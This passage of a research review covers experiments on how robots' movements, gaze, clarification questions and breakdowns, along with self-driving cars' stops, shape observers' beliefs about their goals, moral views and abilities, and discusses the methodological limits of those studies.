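A robot that swings its arm to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle makes its goal clear to someone sitting opposite. Someone watching from the side barely sees the swing, because the arm moves towards or away from them. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, therefore scored paths as they appear in the flat image that the observer sees. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher in this image, so their planner exaggerates the movement upwards instead of sideways.

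In a test with a simulated robot arm, 278 people watched from the side or from a three-quarter angle as the arm reached for one of two bottles. They guessed the target correctly 20% of the time when the planner had ignored their viewpoint and 44% of the time when it had allowed for it. The two paths had the same trajectory cost and duration. The result supported the hypothesis, but both rates were below the 50% expected from random guessing. Unless many observers gave no clear answer, most thought the arm was reaching for the wrong bottle when the planner had ignored their viewpoint. Their confidence is unknown because the scoring counted it as zero for every wrong guess.

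Two simpler tests used a moving dot, and the hypotheses held in both. In one, with 94 people, a screen with a small window hid part of the dot's path. A path that passed the window was more legible than one whose exaggerated movement was hidden, but once the dot emerged from behind the screen, its hidden movements made no difference to people's guesses. In the other, 196 people watched from the side. Planning the path for their viewpoint helped, but the dot eventually had to come down to reach its goal, and several people then wrongly thought it was "changing goals".

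Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni studied observers who can't see the whole room in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022). Online, 300 people each watched 60 clips of a simulated restaurant from a seated diner's viewpoint. In each clip, a robot waiter headed for either the diner's table or another one. Viewers moved a slider to show which table they thought it was heading for and how sure they were, and the clip ran only while they held the slider. Some clips used a standard legible path, planned for someone who could see everything. Others used a path planned for one of five seats, so that a person sitting there could see the informative movements. For the seat with the worst view, planning for that seat raised the visible share of the robot's trip to the diner's table from 25% to 43%.

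Diners with a poor view benefited, reaching the right answer earlier and sticking to it until the robot arrived. Diners who could already see the whole trip did not benefit, so the main hypothesis was only partly supported. Taylor and colleagues also expected a path planned for one seat to work less well for people in other seats, which was true mainly when the robot was going to the other table. The results supported their third hypothesis. Of two neighbours equally far from the intended viewer, the one who could see more of the robot's approach did better.

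On trips to the diner's own table, however, the tailored paths led to more "moments of confusion", when a viewer who had made up their mind became unsure again. The average rose from 0.34 to 0.59 for the worst seat and from 0.38 to 0.81 for the one beside it. Many of these moments came just after a sharp turn. The robot had been closer to the diner's table than to the other one throughout, so the goal should have been clear according to the distance-based formula. Viewers seem to have judged by the direction the robot was heading instead, much like the rule in Baker and colleagues' mazes that uses only the latest step.

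Participants also relied on the robot's face. The simulated waiter could not turn to look at the table it was going to, so its gaze did not signal its goal, but 92 people mentioned its eyes or where it was looking when they explained their choices. One was surprised that it was looking at them when it was going to the other table.

### Whether exaggeration helps

Legible motion usually involves exaggeration. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked whether people exaggerate when they want to be understood. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles 5 cm apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat opposite and ignored them. In the other, the experimenter watched, and participants had to make their choice as clear as possible through movement alone.

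They did change how they moved, but mostly in other ways. The average reach took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and the hand was fully open after 59% of the movement instead of 71%. In 103 of 224 comparisons, people also changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from the top. Large detours of about 15 cm were rare and occurred only when one bottle partly blocked the other. The video did not show small deviations, so it may have missed exaggerations of a centimetre or two. In the pilot phase, two people who already knew the research moved very much like Dragan's legible robot, so a laboratory could easily come to think of such movements as natural.

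The researchers then gave a simulated arm these four cues: exaggeration, a slower reach, an earlier opening of the hand and a changed grip. Thirty people watched 96 clips, stopped each one when they felt sure and guessed the object. Their score was the fraction of the clip they had needed, or 1 if they were wrong, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 without any cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone and 0.44 with all four cues. The researchers had predicted that each cue would affect people's guesses, and all but the opening of the hand did. They had also correctly predicted that some cues would interact. They had expected every combination to make a difference, but only some did, and a few, all of which included exaggeration, made scores worse.

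Kebüde and colleagues suggest that a flat screen may have hidden the depth of the exaggerated reach, which fits the viewpoint findings. But exaggeration has also done less well than expected with a physical robot. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues sat 30 people in front of a two-armed Baxter robot and showed each of them 150 reaches. Ten cups stood in a row within the robot's reach, and people turned a pointer towards the one they thought it was reaching for. They settled on the right cup soonest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at its target. An exaggerated curve came second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had no formal hypothesis about which movement would work best, but earlier work had led them to expect the curve to do better than it did. They suggest that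 the curve confuses people when there are many targets, as in the earlier example of three cups in a row.

In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues also compared ways of moving an arm. According to Kebüde and colleagues, the study found that simple or straight motion can be as clear as legible motion, depending on how humanlike the robot is. Exaggeration seems to work best under the conditions of the 2013 videos, with two well-separated goals and a good view of the arm's swing.

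### When a robot's signals disagree

Most of these experiments give more information about how soon people guessed correctly than about how confident they were when they guessed wrong. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) report accuracy and confidence separately in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*. They made 78 videos, each about ten seconds long, of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, turning, setting off, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crossing. Each of 210 people online watched ten of the videos. They predicted what the robot would do next by choosing one of six answers (turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, or something else) and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

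In some clips the robot gave no signal. In others it signalled with body movements, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, or with lights, written words or a synthesised voice. Without a signal, people were right about 14% of the time, slightly below the 17% expected from random guessing, but their average confidence was about 4.7, above the middle of the scale. Body movement raised accuracy to 44% but lowered confidence to about 4.2.

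These averages include everyone, but the few people who answered correctly can't account for all the confidence. Even if they had all given the maximum rating of 7, the rest would have averaged about 4.3. The robot's path was the same in every clip of a given situation, so a clip without a signal may have held little evidence for any answer, yet people were still fairly confident in theirs.

Explicit signals did much better. Accuracy was 58% with lights, 82% with the voice and 88% with text, and average confidence was above 5.5 for the voice and the text. The gap between text and body movement would probably be smaller on a street. The researchers enlarged the signal display in the videos, and viewers did not have to read it from an angle or hear the voice over traffic. The body movements were also not optimised for legibility.

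In the conflict clips, two signals indicated different actions, so the text might announce a right turn while the robot's body turned left. In some clips the body conflicted with text, voice or lights, and in others two explicit signals conflicted. This part of the study is closest to how robots mislead people by accident in everyday use. A robot that walks straight ahead while reaching sideways for something may lean as though it were about to turn, even though its lights correctly show that it isn't. The lights are a message in Grice's sense, but the lean is more like his tail coat example, because it can lead people to expect something without being meant to tell them anything.

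Conflicting signals lowered people's confidence, and more sharply when the body contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. This suggests that people treated the body's lean as evidence, since it would not have made them doubt the text if they had put it down to mechanics. But confidence did not fall below its level in the clips with no signal, and trust dipped only slightly. That is fairly reasonable, because two conflicting signals leave two likely answers while no signal leaves all six, but it means designers can't count on a contradiction to make bystanders wary. People did better in these clips than with no signal, but it is harder to tell how often they were misled, because Cohen and colleagues don't specify which of the two signals counted as the true one.

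The first hypothesis, that body movement would improve accuracy, confidence and trust, held only for accuracy. The second, that body movement with a matching explicit signal would beat any single signal, held in part, since agreement slightly raised confidence and trust but not accuracy. The third was that conflicting signals would damage confidence and trust, but the effect was weaker than the researchers expected. None of the differences in trust was statistically significant.

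### Passing a robot in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass on much more than where it is going. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) built a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people walked up and down it, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way.

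Each person met the robot under five control methods. In one, the robot moved so as to make its destination clear. In another, it signalled which side it would pass on, a side the researchers had assigned at random before the trial, and kept to that side throughout each encounter. In two others, it adapted to the person. One of these had it take the side the person seemed less likely to choose, and the other had it reinforce whichever side was already emerging. The last method was designed to avoid collisions but not to signal anything. The table shows how long before their closest approach, on average, the robot and the person had settled into courses with a comfortable clearance of at least 0.8 metres. It also shows the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision and how competent people thought it was.

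| What the robot's movement showed | Clearance settled (seconds before closest approach) | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the one emerging | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person's likely choice | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
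| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

Showing the destination was no better than showing nothing. A robot coming down a hallway is obviously going to the other end, so moving clearly towards it adds no information. The movement also misled people about whether the robot would make room for them. They said that the robot "ignored my location" and that they felt "about to bump into the robot each time", and they rated a future collision as more likely than with the adaptive methods, although all five methods included collision avoidance.

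The adaptive methods may have done well partly because people like a robot that gives way, whether or not its movement is clear. The random method helps to separate the effect of clear movement from that of giving way. It ignored people's preferences and followed the usual passing side only about half the time. Clearance still settled earlier than with no signal, and people walked more smoothly, but they did not rate the robot higher. Clear movement seems to have helped people get past the robot, while adaptation improved their opinion of it.

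The researchers expected legible motion to beat motion without a signal, showing the side to beat showing the destination, and adapting to beat a fixed choice. Each hypothesis held only in part. The methods did not differ when people were asked directly whether they could quickly tell where the robot was trying to go. Goyal and colleagues calculated the clearance times and shares of avoidance only after getting that result, so these figures deserve less weight than if they had been planned from the start. The question may also have measured the wrong thing, since people could have known where the robot was going under every method and still been unsure how to get past it.

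In the second study, another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used the two adaptive methods and the one with no signal. The fourth hypothesis was that legible motion would matter more to distracted people, but the researchers found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any method. The clearance times kept the same order, at 2.35 seconds for reinforcing the emerging side, 1.78 for adapting to the person's likely choice and 0.81 for no signal, but people no longer distinguished between the methods in their ratings.

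Distracted walkers therefore responded to differences in the robot's movement that their opinions of it did not reflect. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the walkers may have relied on cues at the edge of their attention. If so, a misleading movement could also send someone the wrong way without that person forming a conclusion they could report. The robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, so even an inattentive person had plenty of time to adjust.

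### What a request to guess leaves out

Most of these studies asked people to guess the robot's goal from a short list of answers. A viewer with a slider between two tables can't answer that the robot waiter is going to the kitchen or has broken down. People who pass a robot at work have no such list and may form no belief about its goal. An error rate of 80% with two bottles therefore means that bystanders would be likely to choose the wrong bottle if pressed for an answer, not that four in five would come away with a false belief. The instructions can also rule out some beliefs. Kebüde and colleagues told their observers that the robot would not try to mislead them, whereas people in the tea task, who were not told this, sometimes concluded that the robot had tried to.

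When people guess a robot's goal from a short clip, their answers can depend on where the clip is cut and where the camera stands. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten models of legibility in two scenarios and found that both the viewing angle and how far the movement had progressed affected people's judgments. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, still used the classic method of cutting a movement short and asking where it was going. Showing the same movements live and on video would help to measure how watching on a screen affects people's guesses. *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) included both conditions, but its participants rated impressions such as hesitation and confidence and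 did not guess a goal.

People who see a robot only a few times may also differ from those who work with one every day. Zhao and colleagues found that observers got faster at guessing the robot's goal over 150 trials. They sped up most with the movement that was hardest to read at first, although it never became as clear as the clearest movements.

Studies that give people a task avoid some of these problems. Examples include the tea task, the hallway, and experiments in which a person and a robot share control of an arm, such as those in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026). But what people do is only indirect evidence of what they believe. Someone who steps aside for a robot may have understood which way it was going, misunderstood and been lucky, or just been careful.

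## Experiments on what a robot seems able or willing to do

A robot can also mislead people about what it would agree to do by asking a single question. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed people a video in which someone tells Pepper, a humanoid robot, to knock over the computer. There are two computers in the room, so Pepper asks which one to knock over. Viewers were then more inclined to think that the robot saw nothing wrong with knocking over a computer. Yet a robot with a strict rule against damaging equipment might ask the same question and then refuse once it had the answer.

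### Why the question comes before the moral check

The misleading question results from the order in which the robot's software processes speech. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe this order for DIARC, a software system for controlling robots. As far as they knew, it was the only one that could both reason about moral rules and ask for clarification. DIARC turns speech into text, works out the sentence's logical structure, and decides whether a question such as "Can you get the ball?" is really a request. It then looks for the objects the words refer to. If two objects fit the words "the computer", the robot immediately asks which one the speaker meant, which researchers call a clarification request. It applies moral rules only later, when it plans actions. Designers chose this order for efficiency, and it does no harm when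 the choice is between a red cup and a blue one.

When a robot asks which computer to knock over, listeners infer that the answer matters and that the robot would knock over at least one of them. They expect questions to be relevant, as Grice observed, and a person who would never knock over a computer has no reason to ask which one. But Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, point out that the software asks only to find out what a phrase refers to, so that it can finish processing the sentence.

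A robot that asks for clarification of an order can seem willing to obey it, and refusing later doesn't entirely correct that impression. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch "the student". If the robot asks whether this means Alice or Bob and then refuses to punch Alice, a listener can still think it would have punched Bob.

### What readers and viewers concluded

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 47 people read about a robot that had received "some rudimentary ethical training" and was standing in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. They answered three questions about destroying one of the computers, on scales from 1 to 7. Then they imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask which one, and answered the same questions again.

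| Average rating (1–7) | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| How permissible it would be | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| How permissible the robot would think it | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| How certain the robot would be to obey | 4.1 | 5.2 |

People changed their minds about the robot's values and about what was permissible, which supported both hypotheses. Even before the exchange, they rated the robot's obedience at about the midpoint of the scale, although they thought it would probably consider the act wrong. They apparently didn't expect a robot's moral beliefs to determine what it would do.

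This experiment had no control group. Williams and colleagues argue that outside events had little time to change anyone's answers, since the experiment took only about four minutes on average. They also argue that the first round of questions drew attention to the morality of destroying a computer but not to clarification requests. But the participants had imagined giving the order themselves, which could also have changed their answers. A companion study, *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?* (Jackson and Williams, 2018), also used written dialogues but compared its readers with a control group.

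The 2019 video experiment replaced the imagined robot with a real one. In a short opening clip, Pepper said that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of the computers, which showed viewers that the computers mattered. The 58 participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Next, half of them saw the exchange about knocking one over, while the other half saw the person ask Pepper to inspect the computer and Pepper ask which one. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

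Ratings rose more in the group that heard the order to knock over a computer. The groups' average changes differed by 1.04 standard deviations for the robot's view and 1.03 for the participants' own. These are large effects, but with only 29 people in each group, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. The Bayes factors were 331 and 310, meaning the data are that many times more probable if there is an effect than if there is none. Researchers usually treat anything above 100 as decisive. Watching someone else give the order seems to have had about as much effect as imagining giving it, so a clarification request may mislead bystanders as easily as the person being asked.

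It is less clear that the robot's question caused the change, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the human's request might have caused it instead. Viewers saw someone who seemed to belong in the laboratory calmly ask for a computer to be knocked over, which gave them a reason to think this was acceptable, whatever the robot answered. Hearing the idea again may also have made it less shocking. The control group can't rule out either explanation, because its video changed the request as well as the question. The ratings before the exchange were low enough to rule out another explanation that Jackson and Williams considered, that people had thought knocking the computer over was acceptable all along, for example because it might be broken.

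The change in people's own ratings may reflect a new understanding of the situation rather than a greater tolerance of damage. They may have decided that the computers were less important than they had thought, or that the robot's makers had a good reason for letting it knock things over. Jackson and Williams raise possibilities like these and suggest interviewing people who have met the robot in person.

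### Checking every reading before asking

Their remedy is to do the moral check before asking the question. The program starts with a list of everything the instruction could mean. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world and simulates carrying out the instruction there. It rejects the reading if the robot doesn't know how to do it, if the surroundings don't allow it, or if it involves a forbidden action or outcome. It also records why.

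If no readings pass, the robot explains why it can't carry out any of them. If only one passes, it says it assumes the speaker meant that one and starts work. If several pass, it asks which of those the speaker meant, without mentioning the readings that failed.

Jackson and Williams demonstrated this with a simulated robot, two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile one. The robot was not allowed to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase.

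| Instruction | Readings that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Red, green | Asks which one |
| Get the vase | Plastic | Says it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and starts |
| Destroy the notebook | None | Explains why it can't destroy either |

The older software would have asked "which one?" in all three cases. The simulation also tests whether the robot can do what the speaker wants, so the new software avoids some false impressions of ability as well. For example, a robot that can't reach the top shelf won't ask which of the boxes up there to bring down.

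The method can still go wrong if the speaker meant a third vase that the robot can't see, because the robot will then fetch the plastic one. Jackson and Williams accepted this risk because waiting for confirmation would slow down people acting in good faith, but they recommend waiting where a mistake would be serious. An instruction such as "Take the thing to the place" might have hundreds of readings, too many to simulate or list. The program also deals only with uncertainty about which object the speaker meant. "Can you punch Shaun?" might be a request or a question about the robot's abilities, and the software picks one interpretation before the moral check begins.

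To evaluate the remedy, the researchers showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, someone arrives at an office, learns from Pepper that nobody else is in, and asks it to steal the cash box. With the old software, Pepper asks whether to steal the green one or the red one. With the new software, it says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. The researchers staged the scene, but the programs generated these replies.

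All four hypotheses held. People who heard the new reply rated the theft as less permissible (Bayes factor of 19) and thought that the robot would too (about 12,900). They also found the robot more intelligent (798) and its reply more appropriate (7,691). The result about the robot's view of the theft is the least surprising, since the robot had just told them that stealing was forbidden.

Both groups heard the same request, so the request can't explain the difference between them, and neither can repeated mention of the crime. The difference must come from Pepper's reply. This partly answers the main objection to the 2019 experiment. But the new reply may have lowered people's ratings while the old one left them unchanged, and the researchers collected no ratings before the video that could show which happened. They allow for this, concluding that the new reply either reinforced the rule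 against stealing or at least avoided weakening it. A third group whose video stopped before Pepper answered would help separate the two effects.

The video of the old software also ended before Pepper could refuse. Jackson and Williams think seeing the refusal might have reduced the difference between the groups but would not have removed it, because refusing to steal one box doesn't rule out stealing the other, though they did not test this. They also note that a blunt refusal can make a robot less likeable, so designers may have to adjust the wording to how serious the request is.

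All of these experiments were about robots. Jackson and Williams wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether the effect would arise with a voice assistant such as Siri, and a search for tests with language-model assistants from 2025 and 2026 found none. The closest work, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), examines how users perceive different ways of refusing. It distinguishes a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of safer information, and a reply that gives only limited information without saying that anything is missing. The last might also mislead users, who may think the assistant has told them everything it can.

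In a chat assistant, the same language model often writes both the questions and the refusals, so the cause that Jackson and Williams identified in DIARC may not apply. But if a user asks for help with something harmful and the assistant responds with a question about the details, the user could still reasonably conclude that the assistant is willing to help.

### Showing what a robot can't do

When a robot grips a cup and then stops, onlookers often can't tell why. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a way for the robot to show what it is trying to do and why it can't, using a movement they call an attempt. Once the robot has found that the cup won't move, its hand has to stay where it is, but its elbow, shoulder and base can still move. The program makes these parts imitate the motion the hand would have made, so the elbow rises while the hand stays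 on the cup.

The program looks for the movement that minimises

c(movement) + (1/λ) × Σ (change from one position to the next)²

while the hand stays at the point of failure and the robot avoids collisions. The second term keeps the movement smooth, and a larger λ makes smoothness matter less. The first term measures how badly the other body parts imitate the hand:

c(movement) = −Σ |v| × |w| × (cos θ)^k

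Here w is an arrow from where the hand is stuck to where it should have gone, v is an arrow showing how far and in what direction a body part moves, and θ is the angle between them. The sum covers the base, the elbow and the shoulder. The minus sign makes the program favor large movements, which are easier to see, in the direction the hand would have taken. A larger k gives more weight to direction. With k = 1, an elbow movement 60 degrees off course counts half as much as an equally long one in the right direction. With k = 3, the value the researchers chose for their videos, it counts an eighth as much.

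Kwon and colleagues also tried having each part of the arm move as it would have if the task had succeeded. When a robot pushes a shelf successfully, its elbow moves inwards as the arm straightens. If the robot copies this movement when the shelf won't budge, it seems to be swinging to the left. Another version, which copied the arm's joint positions, made the elbow drop when the robot was supposed to be lifting. Both versions reproduced the robot's real mechanics, but they conveyed the task less clearly than having the elbow imitate the hand, even though the elbow would not do this in a normal lift.

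The researchers chose the timing and number of attempts through two online studies of 60 people each. A fast attempt followed by a return at moderate speed was clearest, and 58% of participants ranked this timing first. Repeating the attempt three times was clearer than making it once.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks: lifting a heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, or pushing something immovable forwards or sideways. Half saw the robot attempt the task. The rest saw it draw its hand back and return to the object three times, a motion earlier researchers had used to show that a robot was failing.

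The attempt made the goal much clearer. When people ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who had seen the attempt put the right one first, compared with 60% of those who had seen repeated failure. The improvement was largest for the two pushing tasks, because a hand that keeps returning to a shelf could be feeling it or knocking on it, while a hand around a cup already suggests lifting.

The reason for the failure was harder to convey. Among five possible causes, the correct one had an average rank of 1.98 when the robot made an attempt and 3.02 when it didn't. The correct cause, that the cup was too heavy, is hard to distinguish from another option, that the robot wasn't strong enough, so an average close to second place is a fairly good result. People also found a robot that made attempts more trustworthy and were more willing to help it, so all three hypotheses held.

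The robot's software establishes that the cup won't move before the robot makes an attempt. An onlooker who thinks the robot is still straining to lift it is slightly wrong, but correctly understands the task and the obstacle. Kwon and colleagues hoped that understanding one failure would also help people judge what else a robot could do, but they didn't test this. Someone who has seen a robot fail to lift a full jug may still not know whether it could lift a half-full one. The method is limited to tasks in which the hand can't move any further, and it can't show that a robot has failed because of its grip or its vision.

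### Glances that people may read without noticing

Observers also form beliefs about what a robot has in mind. People often reveal thoughts and feelings through small, unintended movements, which psychologists call nonverbal leakage. Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues (2009), in *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots*, tested whether a robot's eyes could reveal something in the same way. In the game they used, one player secretly chooses one of 14 objects on a table and the other asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. When pairs of people played, the player with the secret often glanced at the chosen object just before answering. The researchers then programmed two robots to do the same: Geminoid, which looks almost human, and Robovie, whose face and body are only loosely humanlike.

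Twenty-six students each played eight rounds with one of the robots. In four rounds, the robot glanced at its chosen object for 400 milliseconds before two of its first three answers. In the other four, it waited just as long without glancing, so that its timing gave no clue. As the researchers had predicted, students needed fewer questions and less time when the robot glanced.

Mutlu and colleagues argue that people respond to such glances automatically. Students who said they had noticed and used the glances did no better than those who hadn't, which fits this, but a comparison among 26 people could easily miss a real difference. The second hypothesis was that the glances would help with Geminoid but not with Robovie. The glances made guessing significantly faster only with Geminoid, and fewer students reported noticing Geminoid's glances than Robovie's. But a borderline effect with one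 robot and no clear effect with the other is weak evidence that the robots differ. The glances also helped only students who had pets, perhaps because living with an animal teaches people to watch its eyes.

People can't learn much from a glance alone. In a follow-up, 12 people tried to identify which of the 14 objects Robovie, Geminoid or a human was looking at. They were right 32% of the time for Robovie, 40% for Geminoid and 38% for the human, compared with the 7% expected from guessing. In the game, a glance probably helped students choose between the objects that their questions had not yet ruled out.

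The glances misled nobody, because the researchers designed them and the robot had chosen the object it looked at. The experiment does suggest how glances could mislead, although Mutlu and colleagues did not test any that pointed to the wrong object. If a robot's eyes turn towards a door because a camera behind them is checking for obstacles, people may expect the robot to go through the door and not know why they expect it.

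### A breakdown and what people made of it

*Movement acts in breakdown situations* (Schulz, Soma and Holthaus, 2021) describes misleading robot movements that nobody had planned. The study was meant to compare two ways for a robot to speed up and slow down. Thirty-eight people helped Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, collect cups in a University of Hertfordshire research house. Fetch tilts its head up and down while planning a route because its head contains a depth camera. If Fetch hadn't found a route after 25 seconds, the software made it turn in a full circle to free itself, so people waited about 40 seconds in all.

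The problem had not occurred in the pilot study. In the experiment, the robot made 760 trips between points in the house. It got stuck and turned in a circle on 33 of them, and paused for unusually long on another 26. Thirty-one participants experienced at least one problem.

After each round, participants wrote what they thought of how the robot had handled the task. One thought it paused to check its surroundings, another that it was taking longer to decide, and a third that it was being cautious and therefore safer. Others thought it was confused. One woman had grown more comfortable with the robot by the third round, but when it stopped and turned round in the fourth, she wrote that it seemed "as if the robot lost control". Some participants also saw the camera as the robot's head or eyes. One liked the way the robot bobbed its head, while another asked whether it was normal for it to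 keep lowering its eyes "towards my groin".

Schulz and colleagues sorted the comments into three overlapping themes: competence (53 comments), sentience (51) and the robot's form (23). These totals include comments on rounds that went smoothly, so they don't show how many comments the breakdown added. Asking how the robot handled the task also invited remarks about competence. The researchers point out that people who call a robot "confused" may be using the handiest word for what it did, without believing that it has a mind.

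From these comments they developed the idea of a movement act, modelled on the speech act, a philosophical term for something a person does by speaking, such as promising or warning. A movement act is a movement, or a failure to move, that an observer might take as a sign of the robot's state or intentions, whether or not anyone meant it as one. Designers are meant to go through a robot's movements one by one, asking what each is for and what else people might take it to mean. Fetch's turn, for example, helps it find a route but can look like confusion. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the robot could lower its head before turning, as if in defeat, to show that it has run into trouble.

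The idea is more useful as a checklist than as a theory, since it doesn't predict which meaning people will choose. Participants gave at least four explanations for the pauses alone, and a designer would have to test whether lowering the robot's head made them agree on one.

### Separating the signal from what people expected

Researchers can account for observers' prior expectations by measuring them first, or by assigning observers to groups at random so that the groups' expectations are similar on average. They also need to keep everything except the robot's signal the same.

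| Experiment | Measured expectations first? | Assigned people at random? | What changed along with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a computer, text (Williams and colleagues) | Yes | No | People imagined giving the order |
| Knocking over a computer, video (Jackson and Williams) | Yes | Yes | The human's request |
| Stealing a cash box, video (Jackson and Williams) | No | Yes | The other group heard that stealing was forbidden |
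| Attempts (Kwon and colleagues) | No | Yes | Very little |
| Glances (Mutlu and colleagues) | No | Everyone played with and without glances | Very little |
| Breakdown (Schulz and colleagues) | No | No | The trip, the round and people's experience of the robot |

The gaze experiment best separates the effect of the robot's signal from what observers already expected. Students had little reason to expect the robot to choose one object over another, and the researchers compared each student's rounds with and without glances. In the experiment on attempts, participants were randomly assigned, so the gap between 60% and 95% probably does come from the movement. The 60% is harder to interpret, because part of it reflects what people would expect any robot to do with a cup or a door handle. The researchers could have measured that part by showing some participants a still picture of the hand on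 the object.

However, these two experiments used signals that researchers had designed to be informative. The clarification requests and Fetch's turns were by-products of software written for other purposes, so they are closer to the false impressions that robots give by accident. Researchers could randomly assign people in experiments on the requests because they knew what the software would say, but they could not do this with the turns, which nobody expected. Schulz and colleagues recommend that researchers plan for breakdowns and sometimes trigger them on purpose. Researchers using Fetch could make it turn in a circle for a randomly chosen half of the participants and drive straight for the rest, and ask everyone beforehand how competent they expect it to be.

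## Observations of self-driving cars and robots in public places

People on a public road have a second or two to decide what a vehicle's movement means and act on it. *Designing Motion* (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2022) uses traffic video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to study how they do this. It describes five elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, display preferences and show that they are in a hurry.

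For example, a driver in slow traffic offers a gap to a car waiting in a side street by letting one open ahead. The waiting driver can ask for a gap by edging forward and accept one by pulling out. Indicating is the only one of the five elements whose sole purpose is to communicate. A car always has a speed, a position and a distance from the car ahead, so people will see offers and requests in its movement whether or not its software is making any.

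Approaching fast can have the same effect as refusing to yield. De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, cite studies of roundabouts in which drivers who approached fast were less likely to yield to cyclists. They attribute this to cyclists stopping first when they can't tell whether a fast car will stop, or even could. They also argue that most traffic encounters resemble what game theorists call a Leader game, in which each person would like to go first but would rather give way than have both hesitate. If so, road users can tolerate a machine that always goes second much more easily than one whose actions they can't predict.

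### The family at the kerb

A self-driving car may stop to let someone pass, or because its software can't handle the situation. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) named the resulting confusion "the halting problem". According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed from the back seats of the cars.

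Researchers study these encounters through close video analysis, which treats an encounter rather like a conversation. They play a short clip many times, write down who moved and when, and ask what each movement was a response to. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) explain in *Walking with Robots* that timing matters because the same movement can mean something else if it comes a second later. A car that slows before a pedestrian steps out seems to be offering to let them cross, while one that slows afterwards is only avoiding a collision. The method is good for studying how a misunderstanding develops, but it can't measure how common misunderstandings are, because enthusiasts choose what to upload and researchers choose which clips to study.

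In one clip, a family of four waits at the kerb to cross a residential street in the United States where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross. The car then moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement while someone in the back seat winds down the window and shouts "Sorry, self-driving car!"

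In Brown's view, the car had stopped only to avoid hitting the family, and its software couldn't interpret their signals, so the stop was not a reply to their wave. The family thought the car was yielding. Inverse planning would lead to the same conclusion, since letting people cross is almost the only goal that explains stopping beside them. The wave strengthened this conclusion because the car stopped exactly when a reply would have come. A human driver who saw the wave could have accepted by driving on, so stopping instead would have been a polite refusal, meaning that the family should go first. Waiting for eleven seconds would have confirmed this.

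The video doesn't show what the software was computing. It may have predicted that the family would stay where they were, and planned to drive on. It may also have been yielding to them and stopped yielding just as they moved, in which case their belief that the car was waiting for them was true for 11 seconds and then became false. Human drivers sometimes stop waiting too, but people at the kerb can often tell from the driver's face that this is about to happen. The car would have caused no confusion if it had driven on when they waved or stayed still until they were across.

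### Junctions, shuttle buses and an airport floor

In 2026, Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* reported Brown's account of a similar problem at American four-way intersections, where the car that arrives first should go first. When two cars arrive at almost the same time, human drivers settle the order through small movements. A self-driving car stops and takes a very long time to decide whether to go. The other driver may think it is giving way and pull out. If the self-driving car sets off at the same moment, it stops again, and the other driver is even less sure what the stop means.

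Other people may not be able to tell why a self-driving car has stopped. Brown wrote in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) that stopping was the most common response to an unusual situation in the researchers' recordings. Some of these situations were trivial, such as a traffic cone slightly out of place. Another driver can see the cone without guessing that it made the car stop, just as someone can see a rug without knowing that a robot's wheels slip on it.

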